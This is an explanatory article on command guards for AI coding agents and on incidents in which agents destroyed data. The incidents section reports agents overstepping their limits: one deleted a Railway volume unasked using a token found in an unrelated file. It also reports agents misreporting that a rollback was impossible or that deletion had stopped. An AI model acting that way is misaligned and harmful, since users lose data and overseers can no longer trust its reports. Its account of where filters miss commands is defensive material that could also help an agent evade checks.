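# Stopping destructive commands from AI coding agents with command filters and one-time authorisation tokens

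## What a command guard does and where it sits

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to software, called the harness, that turns the model's output into actions on a computer. The agent can read and edit a project's files, run tests and issue commands to a shell, the text interface through which programmers control a machine. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Agents often run with the credentials of the person who started them, so an agent's command has the same effect as one from that person and can delete files, drop a database or shut down servers in a cloud account.

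A command guard checks an agent's proposed action before it runs and can allow it, deny it, or refer it to a person. Guards are mainly meant for destructive actions, which delete or overwrite data or resources and are hard to undo. A filter is a guard that evaluates the proposed action itself, using either fixed rules or a second language model. A one-time authorisation token is instead a short-lived credential that allows an approved action to run once.

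### A staging database and two words

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove an unused staging database, a copy of the live system. The team once used this copy to test changes. The company manages its infrastructure as code, meaning that files describe its servers, databases and networks, and a tool (here, Terraform) creates, changes or deletes the real resources to match the files. Before changing anything, Terraform computes a plan, which lists the changes it will make.

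The agent deletes the lines for the staging database. In the same edit, it turns on storage encryption for the production database, which customers use. Encryption is one of the settings that cannot be changed on an existing resource. For this harmless-looking change, Terraform's default is therefore to destroy the old database and then create a new one, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing aws_db_instance when trying to add storage_encrypted*, a user added one line and got a plan to destroy a working database.

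The edited file doesn't show that the change forces a replacement. Whether a setting does so depends on the provider, the plug-in for the particular cloud, as a reply in *Destroy & re-create or auto-adjust instance type?* explains. The plan marks the replacement with a comment beside the setting that forces it and, as in HashiCorp's *Recreate resources overview*, a "-/+" sign beside the resource. But the agent's proposed command is only `terraform apply`, which doesn't indicate the replacement. If it runs, it deletes the staging database, as the developer asked, but it also deletes the production database and creates an empty one in its place.

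### From request to effect

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, reduces a coding agent's control loop to four steps: the model proposes, the harness checks, a human approves, and the tool executes. These are the core steps, but checks can also run before the proposal and after the approval.

The developer's request reaches the model as text, as do the files, logs and web pages it reads while working. A check can run even at this early stage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans this material for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent sees it.

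The model then emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here the shell) and what to do with it. The call is only text until the harness runs it, so this is the natural place for a guard. In Claude Code, the guard can be a hook, a program that the harness runs before each action. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook can deny a call, force a permission prompt or skip the prompt, but the user's deny and ask rules apply whatever the hook returns. The harness checks the rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and the first match decides, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has similar checks, including a short list of catastrophic patterns that the user cannot override.

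The "ask" verdict is the awkward one of the three because someone has to answer it. According to the course slides in UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a job scheduled for three in the morning has nobody to answer, so approval exists there only if the system's builder writes it. Vendors have also begun to send the question to a model. Codex users can route approval requests to a reviewer agent, and Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that on several plans a classifier now reviews tool calls in place of the prompt. Such a classifier is a model judge, a language model that decides whether a proposed action may run.

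Guards at this same spot differ a good deal in the information they receive. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research filter of the same name, placed between agent and shell. The filter receives the command and enough context to resolve file paths, but not the user's request or the conversation. Anthropic's judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness strips out the agent's own prose and the output of its tools. In the staging example, that judge would receive the request and the edit, but not the text of a Terraform plan, even if the agent had just printed one, because a plan is tool output.

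Once the verdict is "allow", the shell starts Terraform, which calls the cloud provider's interface over the network. The harness takes no part in those calls. The only remaining controls are limits on the running process, the permissions the provider attaches to the credentials and, afterwards, a record of what changed.

| Point on the path | Check that can sit there | What the check has to go on in the example |
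|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Scan for planted instructions | Nothing, since no hostile text is involved |
| Proposed tool call | Rules, hook, model judge, person | `terraform apply`, plus whatever context the harness passes along |
| Terraform's plan | Check on the list of changes | Both databases, with "destroy" and "replace" beside them |
| Running process | Sandbox | The address of the cloud provider |
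| Cloud interface | Permissions of the credentials | A request to delete the production database |
| After the effect | Record of what changed | The loss |

### Filter, token, sandbox, instruction

A filter checks only the text of a command, and `terraform apply` looks like routine work. Denying it stops the job the developer asked for, while allowing it can destroy the production database. If the filter is set to "ask", the person approving the command sees only the words `terraform apply`, which don't show what it will change.

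With a token, the guard checks whether somebody approved this exact action. Wang argues that earlier studies of coding agents treat authorisation as a judgement about whether an action is safe or in scope. He instead tests binding, the property that an approval is valid only for the action the approver approved. How much binding protects depends on what the approval covers. If the developer approves the text `terraform apply`, the approval covers any set of changes, because the text stays the same whatever the files contain. If the developer approves a plan that only destroys the staging database, the approval does not cover a plan that includes a production replacement.

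*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions an approval must meet to offer any protection. First, an attacker who controls only the agent must not be able to produce the approval. Second, the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. The second condition comes from European payment rules, which tie a confirmation code to the amount and the payee so that it cannot be used to pay anyone else. Terraform's built-in safeguard fails the first condition. `terraform apply` normally waits for a typed "yes", but the prompt appears in the terminal where the agent is working, so the agent can type the answer itself.

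An approval can meet both conditions and still be a mistake. For example, a developer might read that Terraform will replace the production database and approve the command anyway. Kodathala and colleagues exclude that case from their threat model.

A sandbox limits what any command can reach, without judging individual commands. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code decides whether to allow a command from its text before it starts, while the operating system enforces the sandbox boundary on the running process and all its children, whatever they do. By default, a command in this sandbox can write only inside the working directory, and each new network domain needs approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the same split in Codex, where a sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do and an approval policy determines when it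 must stop and ask.

A sandbox is the stronger protection against a stray command that would wipe a home directory, since it does not depend on anyone recognising the command. It does very little in the staging example, because Terraform has to reach the cloud provider to do the work the developer asked for. The sandbox's network proxy filters by host name without looking inside encrypted traffic, so it lets through requests to delete production along with requests to delete staging. Credentials that reach only staging would have helped, because the provider would then have refused to delete production. Liu and colleagues present CARE as a complement to a sandbox because the two catch different things.

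An instruction in the prompt, such as "never delete the production database", does not enforce anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness enforces permission rules, while text in the prompt or the project's instruction file only shapes what the model tries to do. Such instructions are still worth writing because they can keep many bad proposals from reaching a guard. But they probably would not have saved this database, because the agent's edit contains no mention of a deletion.

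### Two senses of "intent", and deletions that people want

Much of the writing on guards relies on the word "intent", which has two senses. The ordinary one is what the user wanted. Users don't write that down in full, so a guard that relies on it has to infer it from a few sentences. Anthropic instructs its judge to infer conservatively and treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches" therefore does not authorise a bulk deletion on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

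The technical sense is the intent record, a structured description of one exact action that software can check and a person can approve. UT Austin's example is a record for publishing a make-up quiz. It lists the operation, the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times, a digest of the questions (a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any question changes) and two preconditions, that the quiz has no attempts so far and that it is not yet published. A record for the staging database would name the deletion and identify that one database. It would also state that the plan changes no other resource, a precondition that provides nearly all the protection in this case.

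An exact record can still differ from what the user had in mind. Wang avoids this problem by writing a policy in advance for what each approval covers and measuring departures from it. His results therefore don't show what any operator believed they were approving. That limitation seems reasonable for testing software, since a written policy, unlike most beliefs, can be checked.

The distinction between the two senses matters because a destructive action may be wanted. Deleting the staging database is destructive, but the user asked for it, so a guard that blocked every destructive action would also prevent the requested work. UT Austin's slides instead sort actions into tiers by consequence and reversibility. These range from reading a repository, which runs automatically, to deleting data, which needs two people or an emergency procedure with extra logging. The tier determines how much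 approval an action needs, and the approval must then confirm that someone wants the action.

A guard without access to the user's request, such as CARE, can judge only whether a command is destructive, not whether the user asked for it. The same deletion command may be routine for one user and disastrous for another, but CARE has to return the same verdict for both.

### Agents that err and agents that somebody steers

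The agent in the staging example makes what Anthropic calls an honest mistake, misjudging how far a change reaches. Anthropic lists three other causes of dangerous actions. In overeager behaviour, the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In prompt injection, instructions planted in a file, web page or tool output take over the agent. The third cause is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its judge to catch mistakes and overeagerness because those are what it found in internal testing.

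A filter is worth more against an agent's mistakes than against an attacker. An agent that errs tends to write a command in its usual form, which a rule for that form will catch, but an attacker who controls the agent can choose a different form. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule on shell commands covers the way its model normally invokes a program and is not a security boundary around that program. An agent may also try to get past a guard when no attacker is involved. OpenAI keeps its reviewer separate from the main agent because optimising an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

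Studies of guards assume different threats, so their results do not always transfer. Wang assumes a benign task and no hostile text. Liu and colleagues assume an adversary who can influence the agent's commands. Kodathala and colleagues assume a fully hostile agent that chooses every call and every word it shows the user. A guard that does well under Wang's assumptions may still fail under those of the other two studies.

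### Measuring a guard

The detection rate is the share of dangerous commands that a guard blocks. A guard that blocks 90 out of 100 dangerous commands has a detection rate of 90%. Some sources instead give the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous commands that the guard misses, which is 10% in this example. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands that the guard blocks by mistake. If it blocks 5 out of 1,000 harmless commands, that rate is 0.5%.

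When dangerous commands are rare, most of a guard's blocks can be mistakes even if its false-positive rate is low. Liu and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.91% for CARE on a balanced test set, but most commands an agent runs in ordinary work are harmless. Suppose 2 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, the guard catches both, and the 0.91% rate still holds. The guard would also block about 9 harmless commands, so roughly four in five blocks would be mistakes. Detection and false-positive rates also depend on how a study counts the verdict "ask". When CARE runs without its model judge, Liu and colleagues count its middle verdict, "warn", as a block, which raises both rates.

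A guard can also fail to return a verdict because it crashes, runs out of time or cannot parse the command. A guard fails open if it then lets the command run, and fails closed if it blocks it. If a guard times out on 10 commands in 1,000, failing open lets those 10 run unchecked, while failing closed blocks all 10, most of which are probably harmless.

Guards differ in what they do by default when they cannot check a command. CARE denies a command that it cannot parse if the text still contains high-risk elements. Codex does not run an action if its automatic review hits an error or times out. Claude Code hooks mostly fail open, according to Anthropic's documentation. On most setups, if a hook crashes, times out or does not exist, the call goes through the normal permission flow unless the user has set the hook's `onFailure` option to "block". Similarly, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude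 Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it.

If timeouts leave 10 commands in 1,000 unchecked by a guard, a configuration error such as a mistyped path in the settings leaves all 1,000 unchecked, because the hook never runs.

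## Incident reports of data destroyed by coding agents

Since July 2025, developers have published many accounts of coding agents destroying data. Several include the exact command or request, which helps guard designers see what input a filter would have received. The accounts cannot show how often such losses happen, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong or a guard stopped a bad command. The press is also far more likely to report a lost production database than a folder restored in five minutes. Most accounts come from the person who lost the data.

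In an early case, in July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting web applications, had deleted the live database of an app he was building there. The database held records on more than a thousand executives. The agent had access to it through the platform, and the only check was Lemkin's written instruction to change nothing without permission. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from production databases.

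### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway

PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms, kept its data on a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the loss of that volume to 24 April 2026. The agent involved was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, describes the task as routine work in the staging environment. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, to send a single request containing the operation `volumeDelete` and the identifier of one volume. Crane says the deletion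 took nine seconds.

Crane had created the API token to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over the whole Railway account. Unlike the one-time authorisation tokens described earlier, it worked for any number of requests. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unasked, both in Cursor's system prompt and in the project's own rules, but these could not block a command. Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, although the same deletion in Railway's web dashboard would have waited 48 hours.

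Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that could not find their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April confirming the recovery.

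Press accounts agree with Crane on the main events, but some of them differ from his version on three points:

- **The task.** Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) calls it infrastructure optimisation, while Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, has the agent working against live infrastructure.
- **The credential.** Business Today says that the agent was "granted access" through an API key. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, turns it into a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud.
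- **The recovery.** Both Jacobs and Techzine report a permanent loss of recent months.

The first-hand statements from Crane and Railway settle most of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab prints the same request as Crane and agrees that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. He also says that the customer has all its data back. The reports of permanent loss match Crane's first post, which he wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, but the recovery made them out of date. Crane is the only source for the staging task, though Railway's account doesn't contradict him.

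Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about how narrowly Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane writes that they cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one tied to a single project and, if the user wants, a single environment, so Crane seems to be wrong about environments. Crane may well be right about operations, because Abdelwahab's list contains no token that can only manage domains. The closest option is a login scheme for third-party apps, in which a user grants individual permissions. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced too powerful a token.

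Railway changed the API within a week. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, users can now undo a volume deletion made through the API within 48 hours. A reply in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, gives the same period. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, and that it will review how users create tokens. An agent can still send the same request, but the deletion is no longer destructive if someone notices it within two days.

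### Database tools pointed at live data

Two other losses involved tools that developers use every week. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, asked Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under his newsletter name, alexeyondata, recounts the episode. He put the new site into the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep the two separate.

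Terraform keeps a state file, its record of the real resources it manages. Grigorev had switched to a new computer and the file was still on the old one, so Terraform planned to create everything from scratch. He stopped the run when he noticed the long list of new resources, but some duplicates already existed. He told the agent to find and delete only those duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and then ran `terraform destroy`. That command deletes every resource in the state file, which now described the course platform.

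The agent used the cloud access available on Grigorev's machine. An auto-approve setting had removed Terraform's typed confirmation. Grigorev still had a chance to stop the command, because the agent announced it and explained that destroying the resources through Terraform would be cleaner. He found this logical and let it run. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automated snapshots, along with two and a half years of homework and project submissions. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows.

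Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev says that mistake produced only the duplicates, and that the loss came an hour later from the swapped state file. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform, and now reads each plan and runs each command himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection, and set up a job that restores a backup every night to check that it works.

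In the July 2026 case, the command that destroyed the data sounds read-only. Antipov (2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about it in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The developer was reworking comparison pages on a personal website. He connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma changes a database's structure through a series of migration files, and this command compares two versions of the structure. To do so, it can use a shadow database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds by replaying the migrations. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database.

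The reset wiped all 22 tables, including the users, the reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated migration files did not include them. The agent had unrestricted access to the database and did not need the developer's approval for any step. He rebuilt most of the site from backups and other copies. Antipov mentions no response from Anthropic or Prisma.

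### Clean-ups that reached other folders

The September 2026 case involved no remote service. According to Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026), a developer gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs on tools for analysing historical stock-option prices. Ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment called "mirror", which required emptying the old one first.

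The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that redirect to other folders. The deletion followed these junctions into the developer's live files and removed about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The other 48,218 were live work, deleted in 103 seconds. The agent needed no special credential, since an ordinary user account can delete its own files. Reports of the incident describe no check that blocked the deletion.

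Recovery failed because the deletion also damaged Git's local store of old file versions. The file names survived in Git's index, but much of the content was lost. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the developer had no remote backup. The whole account depends on one Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses the word "allegedly" and notes that the post has since been deleted. The mechanism is plausible, but no independent source has confirmed the figures.

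A similar loss followed in October, reported in CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026). A Windows user asked Claude Code to analyse a machine-learning competition. The main agent started helper agents, one of which tried to remove temporary files left over from the analysis. Because of an error in its command, it instead deleted 116 GB of the user's documents and projects over about 50 minutes. Some projects survived on GitHub, but most of the rest was lost.

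There have also been "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 deleting files, according to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026). Sottiaux says this happened most often when the user had given Codex full access, with neither the sandbox nor automatic review switched on. The model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, at a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

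Several of these losses began with a clean-up, as did two others in which a command to clear a cache contained badly quoted paths. A user's post on Cursor's forum, *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, describes one, and The CyberSec Guru describes the other, at an Indian heritage project. In all these cases, some deletion was a normal part of the work, but the agents deleted the wrong things.

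### What the text of each command revealed

A filter on shell text can catch a wrong target only if the text reveals it, as it did in two incidents from late 2025. Willison (2025) reproduces a command from December in which Claude Code deleted three project folders and `~/`, the shell's abbreviation for the home directory. The user lost most of the files on a Mac. Docker recounts a case from the month before, in which the agent had created a folder literally named `~` and later tried to delete it, but the shell read the name as the home directory. A simple rule against deleting the home directory would have caught both commands, whatever the agent intended.

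The table sorts the main losses since December 2025 by the route the destructive step took.

| Case | Route | What the text showed | Could a filter on shell text have seen the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home directory, December 2025 | Shell command | `~/` in a list of folders to delete | Yes |
| Grigorev, February 2026 | Infrastructure tool | `terraform destroy` | It could see a deletion, but not that production was in the state file |
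| PocketOS, April 2026 | Direct API call, sent with `curl` | `volumeDelete` and an identifier | Only with a rule for Railway's API |
| Prisma, July 2026 | Migration tool | `prisma migrate diff` and a database address | Only with a rule for the shadow-database option and a list of live addresses |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Shell command | Probably `$HOME` | In part, since `$HOME` might mean the real directory or a temporary one |
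| 48,218 files, September 2026 | File deletion, exact command unpublished | Probably the test folder | Not from the text, because the junctions were on the disk |
| 116 GB, October 2026 | File deletion, exact command unpublished | A wrongly formed command | Perhaps, depending on the error |

Only the incident in the first row would have been easy for a command filter to catch. PocketOS is the next easiest, because the command contained the word `volumeDelete`, which a filter could have matched. But the command used `curl`, which mostly fetches web pages, and lists of dangerous shell commands tend to cover programs that delete files. Even if a filter had stopped the request, it would have had to ask a person for approval, and that person would have seen an identifier without the word "production" in it. For Grigorev and the Prisma user, the deciding fact was in a state file or a connection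 address, so a guard would have had to check those as well as the command.

These verdicts cover only what a filter could have detected, not how often filters do so in practice. The sample is biased towards commands that got through, because a blocked command causes no loss to report.

### Uncertain causes and agents' accounts of themselves

In October 2026 the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost its finished season weeks before broadcast, and accounts of the cause differ. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, while the broadcaster TV4 blamed "the human factor". Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's programme director did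 not entirely rule out AI involvement. Both statements could be true if an agent deleted files that a person had let it access.

Amazon likewise disputed press reports that its coding agent Kiro had caused an outage of one AWS service in December 2025. The company attributed the outage to access controls that staff had misconfigured. Here too, both accounts may be true, since broad permissions let an agent's mistake take effect.

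In another case, the agent was probably not at fault. In May 2026, a Railway customer accused Railway's own agent of replacing a database volume with an empty one (siriuswitje, 2026, *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*). Railway staff replied that the 433 MiB of data was still on the volume and that an outage the day before had corrupted the database's log.

Victims often ask the agent what happened, and its answer becomes part of the story. Crane published one such answer as a confession. It contains a claim that the agent guessed the deletion would affect staging only, and a list of the rules it broke. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because the chatbot itself supplied some of the details. That caution seems right, because a model asked why it did something writes a new text from the conversation so far, and nothing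 guarantees that this text describes what produced the earlier command. The deletion request is solid evidence because Railway received it and published it too, but there is no such support for the claim about staging.

Agents' reports about the current state of the machine can also be wrong, as Lemkin's agent was about the rollback. The Windows user in October tried to halt the deletion and was told that the task had been stopped, but CNews reports that it continued. The agent then checked that the Documents and Downloads folders still existed and concluded that nothing was damaged, although both folders were empty.

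Agents are often right when they report a loss, though. The Prisma agent told its user, unprompted, that it had destroyed the database. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a case outside programming in which Claude listed the lecture notes it had deleted and asked the professor to restore them from Dropbox, which he did. It is therefore worth acting at once when an agent reports a loss, but any claim that the data is safe still needs checking against the disk or the provider's records.

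### Who is to blame

The PocketOS incident is some evidence for blaming the model, since the agent had a staging task and two sets of written rules and still deleted a volume. Crane stresses that he was paying for the best model on sale. Abdelwahab also says the agent initiated the deletion itself, as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. But Crane spends more of his post on the two companies around the model. He faults Cursor for advertising "Destructive Guardrails" when the rule that failed was a paragraph of text the model was supposed to follow. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

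Others fault the user. The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, calls Railway's all-powerful tokens a terrible idea but also asks why PocketOS was storing one in its code. Grigorev drew similar criticism in the Hacker News thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), where one commenter objects that a plan exists so that somebody can read it before applying it. Grigorev agrees that the incident was his fault. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he prioritises limiting access over trying to block every dangerous command. His own case supports him, since an agent without access to the course platform could not have destroyed it, whatever the state file contained.

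This argument is weaker against Crane. Leaving a credential in a project file is careless, but he believed the token could only manage domains, and Railway admits its token page did not make the difference clear.

The evidence is strongest against the provider's interface, because another Railway customer made the same mistake in a report that doesn't mention an agent. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS loss, the customer tried to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleted the wrong one, which held the production data, through the same `volumeDelete` operation (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Railway staff replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only the dashboard. So Railway knew about the gap, but closed it only after the PocketOS story had spread.

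Abdelwahab offers a partial defence. Deployment scripts call the same API and rely on requests with a valid token running immediately. A script cannot type "DELETE" into a confirmation box, but the 48-hour delay avoids this problem because the script still gets an immediate response and the data stays recoverable.

The three positions are compatible, and all three seem to be true of PocketOS. A model that asked first, a token limited to domains or a deletion with an undo period would each have saved the database. The token limit and the undo period are more reliable because they apply to every request, including a tired engineer's, whereas a model may ask first in one run and not in the next.

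Besides an undo period, Crane asks that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as an approval by text message or email. Kodathala and colleagues make this the first of their two conditions for an approval. Crane also suggests typing the volume's name, but this would not meet the condition because an agent that can send the deletion request can also type the name.

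## How rule-based filters in current tools inspect a command

For most of the losses above, the accounts mention no program that checked the command before it ran. Several such programs now exist, and the command `rm -rf build` shows how they differ. In this command, `rm` deletes files, `-r` extends the deletion to a folder and everything in it, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts. The command is usually harmless, because a folder called `build` usually holds compiled files that the project can regenerate. Suppose an agent proposes it while working in a project at `/home/ana/shop`.

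### From proposed command to verdict

In Claude Code, a hook that guards commands runs on the PreToolUse event. The user's settings specify the event, the tool to watch (here Bash, the shell tool) and the program to run. They can also include a condition such as `Bash(rm *)`, so that the program runs only when some part of the command line calls `rm`. If Claude Code cannot work out which commands a line contains, it runs the hook anyway.

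The hook program receives a structured message. Shortened, it looks like this:

```json
{"tool_name": "Bash",
 "tool_input": {"command": "rm -rf build"},
 "cwd": "/home/ana/shop"}
```

The sample hook from Anthropic is a script of about a dozen lines. It takes the command out of the message and searches it for the text `rm -rf`. If it finds that text, it prints this answer:

```json
{"hookSpecificOutput": {
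  "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
  "permissionDecision": "deny",
  "permissionDecisionReason": "Destructive command blocked by hook"}}
```

The harness then cancels the call and gives the reason to the model, which can use it in its next step. If the script finds nothing, it ends without printing anything. The command then goes to the permission rules and may still trigger a prompt, because no output does not count as approval.

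A hook can also give its decision through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 2 blocks the command, and the harness passes the hook's error text to the model as the reason. Code 1 usually means failure on Unix, but Claude Code treats it as a hook malfunction and by default lets the command go ahead, so a script that signals refusal only with code 1 doesn't block anything. If several hooks check the same call, they run in parallel and a single "deny" overrides every other decision.

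Other harnesses require the verdict in a different form. Emanuel and Gordon's *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)* describes a filter for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents. Codex rejects answers with unknown fields, so dcg denies commands there with exit code 2 and plain text. Hermes Agent never blocks a command based on an exit code, so dcg has to print a structured answer instead.

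A hook runs only for the tools listed in its settings. On Windows machines without Git Bash, a Unix-style shell, Claude Code runs commands through a PowerShell tool, and Anthropic warns that a hook matching only Bash never runs there. The manual Claude Code configuration in dcg's documentation matches only Bash, so with it dcg would not check any commands on such a machine. This matters because the two large folder deletions of September and October 2026 both happened on Windows.

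### Permission rules and modes that skip prompts

Claude Code's permission rules need no separate program. A rule such as `Bash(git push *)` matches the text of a command, where `*` stands for any text. Anthropic explains that the harness first splits a line at operators such as `&&` and `;`. The line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed, and one denied part blocks the whole line. Before comparing the text with a rule, the harness also removes wrappers such as `timeout`, which only limit or time another command.

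Some details of the matching make the filter more cautious. A command can begin by setting environment variables, which are named values that programs read. A deny rule matches the command whichever variables it sets, but an allow rule matches only if they are all on a list of harmless ones. A command written in an unusual form is therefore more likely to trigger an approval prompt than to run without one.

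Users write some of these rules by hand and create others by answering prompts. If a user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves an allow rule for `npm test`, which applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. An allow list can therefore grow from individual approvals that nobody considered as a policy.

Hooks come before all of this. According to Anthropic, the permission mode comes between the ask rules and the allow rules, and Claude Code asks a person only if none of these steps has settled the matter. The permission mode determines how much runs without a prompt. If no hook or rule applies to `rm -rf build`, the main modes treat it as follows:

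- Manual mode asks the user.
- The `acceptEdits` mode runs it unasked, because `build` lies inside the working directory.
- The `dontAsk` mode denies it, as it denies everything that would otherwise prompt.
- The `bypassPermissions` mode runs it unasked.

In auto mode, a model judge reviews such commands instead. Deny rules and hook denials apply in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`. Ask rules also apply in `bypassPermissions`, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains.

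A built-in check prevents any mode, allow rule or hook from automatically approving an `rm` command aimed at a critical path, such as the home directory. The check guards against the kind of mistake that deleted most of a Mac user's files in December 2025, although Anthropic notes that it can miss some commands.

Mods, which are add-ons that run inside Claude Code's own process, are an exception to the priority of hooks. On a machine with neither centrally managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a hook or deny rule has blocked.

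### Text, structure and paths

Anthropic's sample hook matches text, which is easy to write and check but cannot separate a routine deletion from a disastrous one. It denies `rm -rf build` because the command contains `rm -rf`, and it would deny the deletion of the home directory for the same reason. It misses either deletion if the options come in a different order. Without the `Bash(rm *)` condition, it would also deny `grep "rm -rf" notes.txt`, which only searches a file for those characters.

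Parsing splits the command into the program `rm`, the options "recursive" and "force", and the target `build`. The order of the options then no longer matters, and the filter can treat the quoted text in the `grep` command as data. hoop.dev's *Block what your AI agents shouldn't do* describes a filter called Fence that reduces several ways of writing a command to one fact, such as "recursive delete of `$HOME`". Parsing also lets a rule deny one target and allow another. However, the target is still only a name, and `build` refers to whichever folder has that name in the current directory.

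The filter resolves the path `build` against the current directory, which is given in the `cwd` field of the hook's message. If that directory is `/home/ana/shop`, the path becomes `/home/ana/shop/build`. If the agent has moved up to `/home/ana`, the same command would delete `/home/ana/build`, which is outside the project. Resolution also expands abbreviations such as `~` and follows links, so a rule can apply to a folder's real location.

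Claude Code's file tools always give a hook the full path. For a shell command, the hook receives the command text and has to resolve any paths itself. Claude Code's own file path rules check both the path as written and the location it resolves to, including through Windows junctions. A deny rule applies if either matches, but an allow rule applies only if both match.

Even resolving the path would probably not have saved the 48,218 live files in the September 2026 case, because the junctions were inside the target folder. A guard would have had to search the folder for links before the deletion started. A resolved path also doesn't show whether `build` holds compiled output or the only copy of somebody's work.

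### Coverage and the origin of the rules

Codex has the narrowest built-in check of the tools compared here. *core* (iceweasel-oai, 2025), a change to Codex's source code, made Codex ask before running potentially dangerous commands, whatever the sandbox or approval settings, unless the user had explicitly approved the command. Its list of such commands began with `git reset`, because one form of it discards uncommitted changes. *Remove git commands from dangerous command checks* (McKinney) later removed the Git entries because they blocked ordinary work, leaving only the checks for `rm` and `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights.

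Codex also keeps a list of commands it considers safe enough to run without asking. *fix*, another change to the source code, tightened that list after a user reported that some Git commands that delete branches or write files were running automatically. Complaints have thus led to rule changes that reduce both needless blocks and unsafe approvals.

*Destructive Command Defence in Depth*, a July 2026 comparison of these tools, reports that a Codex release that month began flagging more forms of forced `rm` and that Codex still flags `git reset`. The second claim contradicts McKinney's code change, which removed the `git reset` entry and is the better evidence unless a later version restored it.

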